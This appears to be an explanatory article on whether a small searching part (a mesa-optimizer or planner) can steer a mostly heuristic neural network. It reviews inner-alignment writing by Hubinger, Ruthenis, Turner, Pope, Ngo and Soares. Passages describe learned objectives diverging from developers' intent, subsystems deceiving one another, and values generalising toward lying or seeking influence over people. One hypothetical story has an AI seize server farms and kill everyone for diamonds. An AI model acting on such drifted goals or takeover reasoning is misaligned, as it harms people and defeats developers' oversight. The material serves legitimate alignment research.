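# Whether an optimizing part can steer a mostly heuristic neural network

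## What the question asks and the terms it uses

In machine learning, learned optimization occurs when a trained model itself searches, comparing possible actions or plans and picking those that score well on some objective. Most writing on the subject treats the model as a single unit that either does this or does not. But a real network may consist mostly of learned reactions and search in only one part, or only in some situations. The question is whether that part can direct what the whole network does, or whether the reactions around it outweigh it.

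The answer matters for safety because the objective of such a search comes from training rather than directly from the developers, and it may differ from what they wanted. A wrong objective in a small searching part is a problem for the entire system if that part can direct the rest, but may have little effect if it can't.

### Networks, blocks and circuits

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. The input is a list of numbers that stand for pixels or pieces of text. Many simple units multiply, add and rescale these numbers to produce an output, such as the next word or a movement command.

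Developers choose a loss function, which measures how bad the network's outputs are on training examples, and then use gradient descent to set the parameters. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. Training repeats this step many times. Because the loss normally depends only on the outputs, the procedure does not specify whether the network produces them by reaction or by search, or where in the network the computation happens.

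Large networks stack their units in blocks, which run one after another. In a residual network, and in the transformer (the design behind current language models), a block does not replace what it receives. It computes a correction and adds it. If x₀ is the encoded input and f₁, f₂ and so on are the computations of the successive blocks, a network of 40 blocks ends with

x₄₀ = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₁) + … + f₄₀(x₃₉),

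and the output depends on x₄₀. The running sum is the residual stream. Every block reads from it and adds to it, so a block affects the output both through its own term and through what later blocks make of that term.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as detecting a curved edge in an image. One circuit can run through many blocks, and a single unit can belong to several circuits.

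### Heuristics and search

A heuristic is a learned rule that maps a kind of situation to a response without comparing alternatives. A driver who always turns left at the fountain on the way home is using one. A driver who compares the routes on a map and picks the quickest is searching. On an ordinary day, both take the same street. If roadworks close that street, the first driver's rule is still to turn left, while the second driver finds another route by comparing those that remain.

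From here on, an optimizer is a system that searches among options for those scoring high on an objective it represents internally. This definition follows *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which set most of the vocabulary. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, however useful its results are. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well but isn't an optimizer because it runs no search; its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer, since it searches through possible parameter settings.

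In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger compared the time and space that search and stored responses require. A lookup table that lists an action for every situation is fast to use but enormous. A search procedure is compact but slower, because it has to generate and compare options each time it runs. Which works better depends on the task. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, as Hubinger and colleagues note, so training gains nothing there by producing a search. Chess is too varied for simple rules to be enough, and the strongest chess programs of 2019 used a tree search that programmers had built in, guided by learned heuristics. So even chess programs, the textbook example of machine search, mix search with heuristics, and it is not obvious how much each contributes to a given move.

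Behaviour alone often fails to distinguish a model that searches from one that holds a bundle of heuristics. Hubinger told Filan that the two can give identical outputs throughout training and diverge only in new situations. He guessed that OpenAI Five, a system built to play the video game Dota 2, was largely a "grab bag of heuristics", even though it looked from outside as if it was trying to win. This was a guess because researchers could not then look inside such a model and check.

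People fit the strict definition badly. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* objects that most human optimization is implicit, so humans would fail the test, even though they are supposed to be the prime example of optimizers produced by another optimization process (evolution). Filan raised a similar doubt about himself on AXRP: he jumps at loud noises, does what his calendar tells him, and cooks when he is hungry. Hubinger replied that nobody could run a large search before every muscle movement, but that people clearly do search some of the time. One could picture a person as a collection of heuristics that occasional careful planning revises. He called humans a non-central example and warned against relying on them too heavily. His reply seems right, but it leaves open how far the occasional planning governs everything else, which is the question here.

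### From "daemon" to "mesa-optimizer"

The idea of an optimizer that arises inside a larger process is older than today's neural networks. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* traces a version of it to a message Wei Dai posted to the SL4 discussion list on December 31, 2003. The standard account of the term "optimization daemon" was published on Arbital, a site of explanatory articles, probably in 2016.

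According to Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, enough optimization pressure on a system can turn it into an optimizer. The main example is natural selection, which shaped DNA for reproduction and in one case produced brains. The brains at first pursued goals that went along with reproduction, and later pursued goals that no longer reliably did. In this usage, humans are daemons of natural selection. In a hypothetical machine case, an advanced AI optimizes one of its own internal systems very hard, and a daemon emerges there and takes over the AI in pursuit of something that used to correlate with the amount of available memory. *Optimization daemons* doesn't explain how a daemon that begins in one part comes to control the whole AI.

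The wiki's history lists two posts from February 2017 about the internal struggle that the example implies. Both are by Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. In the title of one, she predicts that maximally efficient agents will probably have "an anti-daemon immune system".

In June 2019 Hubinger and colleagues proposed the term "mesa-optimizer" to replace "optimization daemon", which they thought misleading because it had come out of discussions of humans and evolution and carried anthropomorphic connotations. "Mesa" comes from a Greek word that they translate as "below" and treat as the opposite of "meta", though a reader later objected that "inside" would be closer. Gradient descent is the base optimizer. If the network it produces is itself an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective that guides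 its search is its mesa-objective.

Hubinger and colleagues restricted the new term "mesa-optimizer" to a neural network that itself implements an optimization process. They warned that it does not mean a "subsystem" or a "subagent". *Mesa-Optimization*, by Rice, Bensinger and Bloom, gives "inner optimizer" as another earlier name for the concept. Hubinger later explained that this name led readers to picture several subsystems emerging inside a network, each acting as an optimizer. He and his co-authors had meant the whole learned algorithm, taken as one optimizer.

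A further comment from the paper's side was that an agent is very unlikely to emerge in part of a model, since it is unclear why gradient descent would favour one. One reader disagreed, arguing that if training resembles evolution on a landscape, it could settle in various places, some of which might contain agent-like parts. Neither side offered evidence from trained networks.

The restriction was reasonable for the 2019 paper's purposes, but it set aside the question of an optimizing part within a larger network. The paper's toy model, for instance, divides optimization between training and the finished network, not among the network's parts. Hubinger and colleagues also say in a footnote that they assume search gives a system enough structure to expect coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for this. The assumption could fail in a network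 where search occupies only a few of many circuits.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe agents "made of parts that can be modified and that can work at cross purposes". The chapter on subsystem alignment, hosted by MIRI, sketches an agent with one subsystem that forms beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. The second may start to fool the first if it becomes much more capable. They conclude that a design should not depend on its parts being about equally powerful. They concede that treating the two subsystems as separate agents with their own goals is not very realistic, and they do not say how a circuit in a trained network would gain or lose influence over the rest.

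### Where the search sits

An imaginary network helps distinguish the possibilities. It has 40 blocks and drives a delivery robot around an office building. Blocks 1 to 17 turn camera images into a description of the surroundings. Blocks 18 to 23 contain a planner, which is the part of a network that searches. Given a target room, the planner compares routes and adds the best next move to the residual stream. Blocks 24 to 40 turn the stream's contents into wheel commands. Everything outside the planner is heuristic, with rules such as slowing down near people, backing away from stairs, and heading for the charger when the battery is low.

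In this network the search is confined to a range of layers. It could instead be confined to a circuit of perhaps a few hundred units out of many thousands, scattered across all 40 blocks among units that do other work. No run of blocks would then contain the planner and nothing else. Search could also be confined to certain contexts. Much of the network might help compare routes when a corridor is blocked, while the same units produce habitual responses on ordinary days. These kinds of confinement can combine, since the planner in blocks 18 to 23 might do nothing on familiar routes. But evidence for one kind is not evidence for another, because a network that plans only on rare occasions may have no separate planner to remove.

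### What it means for a part to be in control

"Control" is also ambiguous. It can mean the planner's share of the output, measured in the final sum or in the wheel commands. Six of 40 blocks is 15 percent, but their terms could make up more or less than 15 percent of the sum.

It can also mean control over where the output leads. Rules about obstacles and speed might produce nearly all the wheel commands, and the robot might still end up in whichever room the planner has as its target. By contrast, a circuit that smooths the turning of the wheels affects every command but has no influence on the destination.

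Steering can also mean control in a few cases that matter. Suppose the planner makes no difference on 99 trips out of 100, but on the remaining one it determines whether the robot enters a room that is off limits. Its average influence is tiny, but that average is misleading if the one trip does the damage. MIRI's chapter makes a related point about training. Some outputs matter much more than others, so a low average loss is weak reassurance about the critical ones.

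Steering means control over direction. A part steers the system if changing that part's target, with the rest held fixed, changes the outcome the system brings about. Suppose someone switches the planner's target from room 12 to room 30 and leaves every other parameter and input alone. If the robot then goes to room 30, the planner steers. If it still goes to room 12 out of habit, or goes to the charger as it would have done anyway, the planner did not steer on that trip. Removing the planner would be a poorer test. The robot might stall without it, but it would also stall without its image processing, which does not set the destination.

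The test is whether the outcome changes with the target, which is a weaker condition than the outcome matching the target. An example Filan gave on AXRP shows why the difference matters. A programmer writes a maze program with a variable called "my_utility", which holds the length of the path, and a function called "my_maximizer", which minimizes by mistake. The program finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that the program's real objective is the negative of the one in the variable. Putting a different function in "my_utility" changes the path, so that component steers. But someone who read only the variable, and not the code around it, would predict the opposite of what happens. Likewise, the effect of a planner's target in a network depends on what later blocks do with it.

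Steering also does not require search. The robot's charging rule has a target of sorts, a battery level, and raising that target from 20 to 60 percent would change how the robot spends its day. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* similarly distinguishes mesa-search from mesa-control, where a learned policy steers the world whether or not it searches. The post suggests that people worry less about mesa-control because it is hard to see why a network would memorize effective strategies for an objective it never trained on. So a planner and the heuristics around it can both steer, and the dispute is over which prevails and when.

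One view is that a small planner comes to direct the rest of the network and uses the heuristics to reach its target. Another is that the heuristics direct or outweigh the planner, because they determine when it runs, which options it compares and whether its output has any effect. A third is that the split between planner and heuristics is mistaken, and that any optimizing is spread through the network.

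## The view that a small planner comes to direct the rest

A small planner can direct a network of heuristics only if training produces a network that contains both. Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of why it might. They count optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies under consideration, so ten bits narrow 1,024 candidates to one. Some bits come from training, which tunes the network's responses in advance. The rest come from the network itself, which can search for a good action in the situation it faces.

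In the model, an environment consists of N different situations, or instances, and each needs a completely different policy. P is the total number of bits that training can supply, which should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The trained network applies x bits by search in each instance, and f(x) is the number of training bits needed to build a network that can search that much. Whatever is left of P goes into tuned responses, and training has to spread it over all N instances. The search doesn't need spreading, because the network only searches in the instance it is in. The optimization applied to each instance is therefore

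(P − f(x))/N + x,

and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest, with f(x) no greater than P.

The paper gives no formula for f. Suppose, for illustration, that f(x) = x² and P = 10,000 bits. An extra bit of search then uses about 2x bits of training, which takes 2x/N bits from each instance. Adding search helps until 2x/N reaches one, so the best x is N/2, up to x = 100, where building the search uses all 10,000 bits.

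| Instances (N) | Best x | Bits per instance from tuned responses | Total bits per instance | Share from search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | about 0.5% |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 40% |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

With 10 instances, search adds only 2.5 bits to the 1,000 that training could have supplied without it. With 200, it doubles the total from 50 bits to 100. In between, the best network combines search with heuristics. The exact figures depend on the invented function f, but whatever f is, a larger N never reduces the best amount of search, because it only makes the effort of building the search matter less.

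Hubinger and colleagues admit that the size of N depends on how finely one divides up the environment, and they suggest varying N at one level of detail at a time. For the delivery robot, turning a wheel works the same way in every building, so N is small for wheel control and heuristics are enough. Floor plans differ from building to building, so N is large for routes and search is useful. On this reading, one should expect a mixture, with search at the level where the robot's course is decided.

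Their other argument is that search is more compact than stored responses, which also suggests that the planner could be small. If training favours short descriptions, it may produce a general path-finding procedure even when training uses only one maze. A penalty on slow computation favours heuristics prepared in advance instead.

Both arguments are about which network would score best, but gradient descent can only reach a network through a series of small improvements. The paper concedes that a search algorithm may not help at all until much of it is in place.

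The share of bits doesn't measure control, and neither does the share of the output. Five bits are enough to pick one room out of 32, so the half a percent in the first row of the table could still determine where the robot goes. In the second row the search supplies 40 percent, but the charging rule might set its target, in which case the search only finds the best way to the charger. The model also adds the two contributions together, as if both always improved performance. It therefore can't represent a planner and heuristics that work toward different outcomes, which is the case in dispute.

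### Heuristics first, then search

In *Value Formation* (2022), Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment on the forum LessWrong, describes how a planner could go from serving the heuristics to directing them. He starts with an agent that has only heuristics, which together earn perhaps half the available reward. Training is greedy, meaning each step makes whatever small change improves performance now, regardless of its later effects.

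At first the heuristics are separate and don't share knowledge. One circuit has learned what cats look like and another what mice look like, but there is no common store of facts about animals. Since a cat nearby changes the odds of a mouse nearby, pooling the information improves prediction, and Ruthenis expects training to merge the fragments into a shared world-model. He also expects a shared channel, because two heuristics can recommend incompatible actions. Each heuristic writes to the channel how strongly the current situation activates it, and these strengths determine which one wins. The heuristics can use different scales, so one whose strength ranges from 0 to 10 will always lose to one whose strength ranges from 30 to 500.

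Ruthenis assumes that training adds general-purpose search because fixed heuristics are not enough in a complex environment. General-purpose search is a planning routine that accepts any goal stated in terms of the world-model and returns actions.

He gives several reasons why training wouldn't aim the new search straight at the reward. The world-model may contain nothing that corresponds to the reward, just as people in the Stone Age had no concept of genes. Even if it does, building a goal around that concept could take many training steps, during which the search would contribute nothing. A search that ignored the heuristics would also lose the information they encode. For example, a robot's rule for backing away from stairs reflects the fact that stairs are dangerous, which the world-model may not represent. Removing the rule would immediately make the robot perform worse, and a greedy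 training process doesn't favor changes that hurt performance now, even if they would improve it later.

At first, the heuristics control the search. They can set the problem it solves, as pain does when it forces a person to think of nothing else. They can bias the search while it runs, as when someone flinches from a plan that involves something frightening. Or they can override its answer, as when a person jumps back from a sudden threat. Ruthenis thinks people show all three kinds of control and expects a trained agent to as well.

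The mechanism described so far consists of a world-model, a channel and a search routine. Researchers could look for each of these in a network, and each has an immediate use that gradient descent could reward. The mechanism also leaves the heuristics in charge. Alex Turner helped develop shard theory, which explains behaviour by many learned influences active in different contexts. Commenting at length under *Value Formation*, he said he thought the search probably originates in heuristics that call on planning machinery. Ruthenis found this plausible but was not sure of it, and said his argument was meant to hold wherever the search originates.

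### How the heuristics lose control

The search now has access to the world-model and to the strength of each heuristic's recommendation, but not to the reasons behind the recommendations. Training could close this gap by rewriting every heuristic in a form the search can use, which would take many small steps for each one, or by making the search better at modelling the rest of the network. Ruthenis thinks the second would plausibly be faster. This argument about what training would favor is loose, because it compares how much change each outcome would require without measuring either amount.

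The search would then collect statistics on when each heuristic fires and what follows. It could also run the world-model on imagined situations, see how the heuristics respond, and infer what each one tends to bring about. Turner said that he could not picture this, and Ruthenis answered with an example. A person camping in an unfamiliar forest hears crunching sounds at night and is suddenly alert, without knowing why. After an animal attacks, the person works out that the alarm guards against ambush. With this knowledge now explicit, the person can camp away from a noisy waterfall, watch for strange smells, or teach a child what to listen for. The person can also ignore the alarm when the same sounds trigger it in a forest that certainly has no predators.

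That last case shows why Ruthenis thinks the heuristics lose control. Once their knowledge is in the world-model, the search can apply it in situations where the heuristics never fire, and can disregard the heuristics where they fire wrongly. The search also begins to set the problems for its own later runs, which the heuristics used to do. As it becomes more useful, training gives it more computation and reshapes the heuristics to suit it, so the planner can start small and grow. The heuristics are at a further disadvantage if the network's parameters stop changing after training, because the planner can still form new concepts while the network runs, but a fixed rule can't learn to respond to them.

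A planner may be able to predict a heuristic without being able to stop it, just as someone may know exactly why spiders frighten them and still be frightened. But the planner doesn't always need to stop a heuristic to steer. If the robot's planner can predict that the robot will back away from stairs, it can choose a corridor without any. If it can predict that the battery rule will take over at 20 percent, it can schedule the distant rooms first. The heuristics still produce nearly every movement, but the planner determines which of them fire by choosing where the robot goes. This seems to be the strongest part of the case, because it requires only that the planner can predict the heuristics and has some choice over the situations the robot encounters.

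Turner doubted that the heuristics would be so hard to read. He expected them to share parts and formats, because training should not produce five heuristics that each work out separately whether the far side of a room is reachable. Ruthenis replied that even with common inputs and outputs, one could learn what a heuristic aims at only by watching what it does. If Turner is right, the planner could get the heuristics' knowledge more easily, which would speed up the takeover but also remove much of the reason for training to produce a search that analyzes the rest of the network.

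A more damaging objection concerned the search itself. *Value Formation* describes a search that finds whatever actions bring the world-model closest to the target. Turner pointed out that a person who wants ice cream within three hours doesn't spend all their money hiring friends to fetch it from different shops. He expected the search to consist of heuristics too, such as checking memory for relevant facts, generating five candidate outcomes and using the shards that called the search to select among them. Ruthenis answered that the problem passed to the search includes how much effort to put into it, and that the search uses heuristics but isn't made of them. The disagreement matters because if shards rank the options inside the search, there is no independent planner to take control from them.

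Turner also said that he did not see why the heuristics would lose control, and that the account relied too much on what training would select for. Ruthenis replied that he had tried to reason about which small change would help the network next. But his main defence of the takeover compares finished designs. He argued that a planner aimed at the reward itself would, given some time, match any collection of shards, since it could build whatever shards it needed, and that it would do better in unfamiliar environments. He therefore expected training to tend toward fast heuristics governed by such a planner. That may well be the best design, but he had already said that no gradient leads to representing the reward directly, which is why his account needs the long detour through the heuristics.

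When Turner asked why a shard that cares about people would support a plan in which people die, Ruthenis said that it would not. He thought that in an advanced agent, the shard's support would count for less than the planner's interpretation of its goal. But Turner was questioning that claim, and Ruthenis gave no new reason to believe it in his reply.

Another reader suggested that the process could stall if heuristics that call on the search already do well in training, because little error would remain to drive further change and the heuristics would stay in control. Ruthenis accepted this for a network trained in a single environment, but gave the counterexample of an AI trained to make people happy in many societies with different norms. Any fixed set of norms would fail in the next society, so training would reward a procedure for working out what the norms are for. The variety of societies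 corresponds to N in the earlier model. Both arguments predict that the search will gain little control in a narrow training environment and much more in a varied one, which an experiment could test.

### From many goals to one

Even a planner that has modelled every heuristic still has a long list of goals, each tied to a context. Ruthenis calls the next step value compilation. Suppose two heuristics each keep a different quantity near a set level, and together they hold steady a third quantity further down the causal chain. The planner infers that both heuristics serve to control the third quantity, and from then on pursues that goal directly. It no longer tries to control the first two quantities, even if they drift. Ruthenis gives the example of a vain man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows. He concludes that he values status, and would then happily swap the cars and pillows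 for yachts and champagne.

The robot's rule about slowing down near people might become the goal of not hitting anyone. The planner would then send the robot past people at full speed whenever it predicted no collision, which the original rule would have prevented.

If the planner finds no common purpose among the goals, it weighs them by the strength of the heuristics behind them. The result also depends on the order in which the heuristics come into play. A person who enjoys pictures of spiders and facts about them may decide that they like spiders, then move to a country full of them and discover a fear. If they had experienced the enjoyment and the fear together, they might have settled on mild interest. The result is hard to predict from the starting heuristics alone.

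Value compilation happens while the network runs, without gradient descent, and Ruthenis describes it in enough detail that one could write a rough program for it. His explanation of why a network would run it needs more support. He argues that an agent with many separate goals works against its own earlier and later plans, that consulting a long list of rules before each decision is slow, and that a single abstract goal carries over better to unfamiliar environments. These are advantages of having finished the process, and they don't explain why a network would start it. He also proposes that training could build in the task of unifying the goals, because no single heuristic's goal tracks the reward well and only the combination does. That would explain why the process starts, but it is a conjecture about gradient descent, without evidence from a trained network.

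Turner strongly disagreed that agents approach a single overriding goal as they improve. He described utility as closer to a yardstick for trade-offs, such as how many diamonds to give up for ice cream in a given context. Ruthenis granted that some goals would never merge. He expected an agent with a diamond shard and an ice-cream shard to settle on an exchange rate and then pursue a weighted sum of the two. But if the weights come from the strengths of the shards, as in his own account, the heuristics determine the trade-off that the planner carries out.

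A reader asked why planning that already serves an older goal would let compilation replace that goal. Ruthenis answered that a search for an escape from immediate danger isn't aimed at protecting the wish to survive from later revision, and that the drive to compile might exist before the agent could resist it. He conceded that the process can freeze at any point. Some people, for example, distrust abstract arguments for the greater good and keep their rules. *Value Formation* also allows for heuristics that interfere with compilation, and predicts that these will have more weight in the result than heuristics that can't.

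### Value systematization

In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo describes a related way that many values can become few. An agent systematizes its values when it comes to represent them as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Utilitarianism is his clearest example. Someone who values honesty for its own sake may come to care mainly about welfare, value honesty only as a means to it, and start to lie when lying helps. In an AI, the desires to appear trustworthy and to connect emotionally with people might both become a desire for influence over them.

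Ngo's account doesn't require a separate planner. Gradient descent could simplify the values directly, since training is known to favour simple solutions, or the model could reason about its values and training could then build the conclusions into its parameters. Ngo contrasts this preference for simplicity with conservatism, the tendency to keep existing values. Gradient descent changes a network only a little at a time, and early layers can be harder to change than later ones. Values can also become narrower. A model that values resources in general, but is then trained only where money is the available resource, may end up valuing money.

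Ngo expects early human-level AI systems to be more conservative than people, because human brains face tighter limits on size and data and so have more need for simplicity. He also notes that people rarely feel an urge to systematize their taste in food. He calls the idea very speculative, but it strengthens the case that a few broad values could leave others with almost no influence, a possibility he thinks discussions of shards have neglected. But it is weaker support for the claim that one part comes to direct the rest, because the dominant values could be spread across the whole network.

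In a comment under *Value systematization*, Ruthenis said that he had once held an almost identical model but had since moved away from it. He argued that people systematize their values mostly when they do moral philosophy with explicit reasoning, so the human case is little evidence about gradient descent. He added that if an agent values three things, discovering a simpler principle behind them gives it no reason to value the principle instead. A drive to systematize would have to be a value itself, strong enough to outweigh whole groups of other values. He still found his earlier account of how training could instil such a drive plausible, but no longer thought it necessary.

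He proposed instead that agents reason at several levels of abstraction and, for convenience, translate their values into more abstract goals. Someone who cares about Alice and Bob and is planning on the scale of countries may aim at a strong economy because it helps both of them. The abstract goal remains a means, and the agent occasionally checks it against the original values. People sometimes forget that it was a means and drift toward valuing it for itself, but an ideal agent would not.

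This revised view gives the planner less control than *Value Formation* does. Changing the planner's broad goal would change the outcome only until the next check against Alice and Bob. Ngo objected that the original values are often too vague to check anything against. A rule against lying doesn't define what counts as a lie, and two conflicting rules don't determine which one wins, so an agent that wants clear answers has to revise them. Ruthenis replied that people with conflicting rules do eventually choose, by whichever value is stronger. Ngo thought the same problem remained, since the choice would then depend on small differences in strength that had never been specified.

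## The view that the heuristics direct or outweigh the planner

If the strength of competing heuristics determines what a planner pursues, the heuristics direct the planner, however good it is. People often confuse this claim with another, that many shallow circuits produce most of what a network does, so any planner among them hardly matters.

The delivery robot shows the difference between directing the planner and outweighing it. The heuristics direct the planner if the charging rule sets its target. The planner still searches as well as before, and may find a route to the charger through a service lift that no rule would have produced. The heuristics outweigh the planner if it sets a course for room 30 but hundreds of small rules about doors and corners keep the robot on the route it has driven most often. In that case the planner still has its own target, but the target doesn't affect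 where the robot goes.

### How shards direct a planner

Shard theory, which Turner and Quintin Pope set out in September 2022, is the best-known version of the claim that heuristics set the planner's goals. Shards form through reinforcement learning, which strengthens the computations that led to a reward. Pope and Turner's main example is a baby with a pouch of juice.

The baby starts with a reflex to grab and drink any juice in front of it. It is also learning to predict its surroundings, so it has a crude world-model. One day the juice is behind the baby but within reach, and the baby happens to turn around, sees it and drinks. The reward strengthens both turning and drinking when the world-model places juice behind the baby. After many repetitions, the baby's responses depend on where it believes the juice is, even when it can't see any. Crude planning can develop from similar rules,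 such as making a movement if the world-model predicts the movement will bring juice into view.

Other shards develop at the same time, and they conflict. A baby that kept turning from the juice to a friendly adult and back would reach neither, so training favours a planner that settles on one course. Pope and Turner call the shards' influence on this choice "bidding". When the juice shard is active, it makes the baby more likely to carry out plans expected to lead to juice, and perhaps less likely to carry out others.

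They describe this only in words, but invented numbers can illustrate how it could work. Suppose a second shard favours contact with people, and the planner picks the plan with the highest total bid.

| Plan | Juice shard | Contact shard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn around and grab the juice | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Crawl to the adult | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Get the adult to pass the juice | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The planner picks the third plan. Neither shard ranks this plan far above the baby's other options, and only the juice shard would score it at 5. If the adult leaves the room, the contact shard becomes inactive, the third plan stops working, and the baby turns around. If someone altered the juice shard to respond to crackers, the same planner would look for crackers.

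So the shards steer, and the planner's skill determines how well the baby gets what they favour. An experimenter could easily miss this in a network where a shard passes the planner an explicit goal, because overwriting that goal would change the outcome and the planner would seem to be steering. To detect the shard's influence, the experimenter would also have to change the shard and see whether the planner's goal changed with it.

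Turner guesses that even advanced shards share one world-model and can't use private ones. A reader of the theory suggested that shards may be more separate, because people recall bad memories more easily when they are upset, and a memory that juice tasted sweet is already a tiny world-model that favors an action. If each shard has its own predictions, there may be no single planner for the shards to direct.

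### A strong planner serving a narrow shard

Turner applied the theory to an imaginary AI that values diamonds. He made up many of the details and did not offer the story as his best guess about how advanced AI will arise. In his story, developers first train a network to predict data and imitate people, which gives it a concept of diamonds. They then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching sapphires, other shiny objects or chairs. The network first learns something close to a reflex to move toward a nearby diamond.

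Later tasks range from mazes to chess, and each ends with the AI next to a diamond. Reward therefore keeps strengthening the diamond shard and whatever planning helped the AI succeed. Eventually the shard connects to a general planning routine. The routine generates a rough plan, the world-model predicts the results, and the shard shifts the plan toward more diamonds.

In the story, the AI takes over the world's server farms and kills everyone. Training never rewarded it for seizing server farms, but the planning routine can find that step, and the diamond shard favours the result. Turner allows this ending because the story is only meant to produce an AI that makes a lot of diamonds. A planner that serves heuristics can be as dangerous as one that directs them. The risk depends on what the governing shard favours and how well the planner searches, and a developer who looked for a bad goal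 only inside the planner might find none.

Nate Soares of MIRI doubted that the AI would still care about diamonds by then. In *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, he argued that training focused on diamonds yields an unintelligent robot that moves toward diamonds, while environments that demand real thinking would also reward goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner replied in the comments that his mazes and chess games do demand thinking. He agreed that other shards would form, but did not see why they would replace the diamond shard.

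Soares also expected training to produce goals about glittering things or being near diamonds, rather than about diamonds existing. Turner asked why these goals would replace the intended one rather than form alongside it. He still named a badly formed diamond shard as one of the main ways he expected the plan to fail, but thought fairly simple changes to training might prevent it.

Their deepest disagreement was about reflection, when the AI examines its own shards and resolves conflicts between them. Turner gives the example of an AI that goes to look at nearby diamonds and so misses a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. It could have taken the 100 first and looked at the nearby ones afterwards. He expects the shards to settle on a joint policy that avoids such losses, which he calls a values handshake.

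Soares replied that the outcome is very sensitive to how the AI resolves each conflict. A person may loudly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only faint unease about it, yet the unease may be what survives reflection. Turner answered that an AI that decides mainly by counting diamonds would reject any new values that led to fewer diamonds. He added that to survive, a shard must be both strong and active while the AI reflects. His answer therefore depends on the diamond shard being strong at the moment of the handshake, which Soares was questioning.

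One commenter under Soares's post thought reflection would mostly preserve the one or few shards most closely tied to the planning machinery, such as a drive to do science or gain power. The rest would be like an urge to eat ice cream on sight, which a person plans around but doesn't consider a moral value. This would largely restore the view that the planner takes charge, except that the shards closest to it would supply its goals. Another commenter replied that reflection is a context like any other, so developers could reward the AI for reaching the conclusion they want while it reflects. Whether developers would need to do this depends on how strongly a shard trained in mazes activates during reflection, which nobody in the discussion had measured.

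In another exchange under the post, one reader doubted that people stop wanting children as they become smarter just because evolution also gave them curiosity and other drives. Someone replied that people with more education and income tend to have fewer children, and that they use contraception and keep pets instead of having babies. The first reader objected that even in rich countries, almost no one gives up having children for the sake of education. Costs and social customs also affect family size, so the example is weak evidence about reflection. It does suggest that an old drive can persist while having much less effect on what people do.

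### From shards to agents

Richard Ngo, whose account of value systematization also starts from many separate values, complained that shard theory is neither a theory nor a hypothesis. He sees it largely as a new name for the default assumption of many machine-learning researchers, that networks are sets of heuristics. He wanted an account of how simple heuristics combine into larger units, which combine again and become more goal-directed at each level. He thinks Turner and Pope were so intent on rejecting the idea of a perfectly rational maximizer that they neglected how rational agents could emerge from shards.

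Shard theory's own descriptions of shards leave a gap between simple heuristics and sophisticated agents. Pope and Turner estimated that most shards are optimizers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is. But the overview *Shard Theory* says that shards in large networks may be sophisticated enough to negotiate with one another, and that this might explain why people act against their own better judgment. Another critic said that the theory doesn't explain how a bundle of heuristics becomes an agent, and only moves that old mystery inside the head.

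Turner replied that he was not ignoring the question and had once written about it in some detail. He mentioned the diamond story only as less closely related work, on how an agent's values might converge on a single utility function, or one consistent way of scoring outcomes. He admitted that a substantial gap remained, and said he had become stuck and burned out after writing only the introductory material. He had also begun to doubt that more theory was worth the effort until someone had tested its basic claims in real systems, and he turned to experiments, including some on a network that solves mazes. But he rejected the comparison with the default view. As he understood it, the default view describes a collection of shallow statistical functions, whereas shard theory describes heuristics that interlock and gradually build up intelligence.

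The claim that heuristics govern a planner differs from the claim that they outnumber it. Ngo's objection still matters for the question of control, because the juice example explains how a shard could come to use planning but not what happens when one shard plans much better than the others. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* lists nine theses that the writer LawrenceC attributed to shard theory, including that "agentic shards will seize power". The person who opened the discussion had used the same prediction to criticize the theory, and was no longer sure whether the theory is meant to hold after the seizure or only before it.

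One person who replied there thinks shard theory describes how current language models decide fairly well, and describes animals better than adult humans. They expect more intelligent systems to become more coherent, perhaps to the point of maximizing whichever goals win the competition. If so, the shards would govern the planner only temporarily, though the reply includes no measurement of when this would change.

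### Many shallow circuits

An extreme case of the claim about numbers is Blockhead, an imaginary machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. It seems intelligent because it looks up every reply in an enormous table. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a sceptical view that language models approximate Blockhead. On this view, they may be more flexible than a fixed table, but they still rely on word statistics or on a broad set of heuristics that pick up shallow correlations.

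Some versions of this view concern only behaviour. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) claims that a large language model (LLM) succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. If so, a task's rarity should predict a model's success better than it predicts a person's. One could test this with "chmess", a version of chess with altered rules. But failure at chmess would reveal little about how the network works internally, because a model with a real planner would also fail if its world-model contained the wrong rules.

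A proposal from early 2026 describes an LLM's internals as a giant lookup table whose entries are circuits instead of answers. A quick, mostly parallel process picks the circuits that suit the text so far, and they compute what comes next. The circuits can share units, which researchers call superposition, so their number can grow faster than the width of the network. They can also correct errors and use one another's outputs. But each circuit has limited depth, so it can chain together only so many steps.

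The proposal's author estimated this depth for GPT-3, a language model whose residual stream is 12,288 numbers wide. When two square matrices of that width are multiplied, each entry in the result is a sum of 12,288 products. Adding the products in pairs, then adding the results in pairs until one number is left, takes 14 rounds, because 13 rounds can add at most 8,192 numbers (2¹³) and 14 can add up to 16,384 (2¹⁴). Each matrix multiplication therefore adds only about 14 steps to the chain, even though it involves a huge amount of arithmetic in parallel. The short chain limits a search that must finish with one option before it starts on the next, but a network could still compare several options at once, so a small planner could exist.

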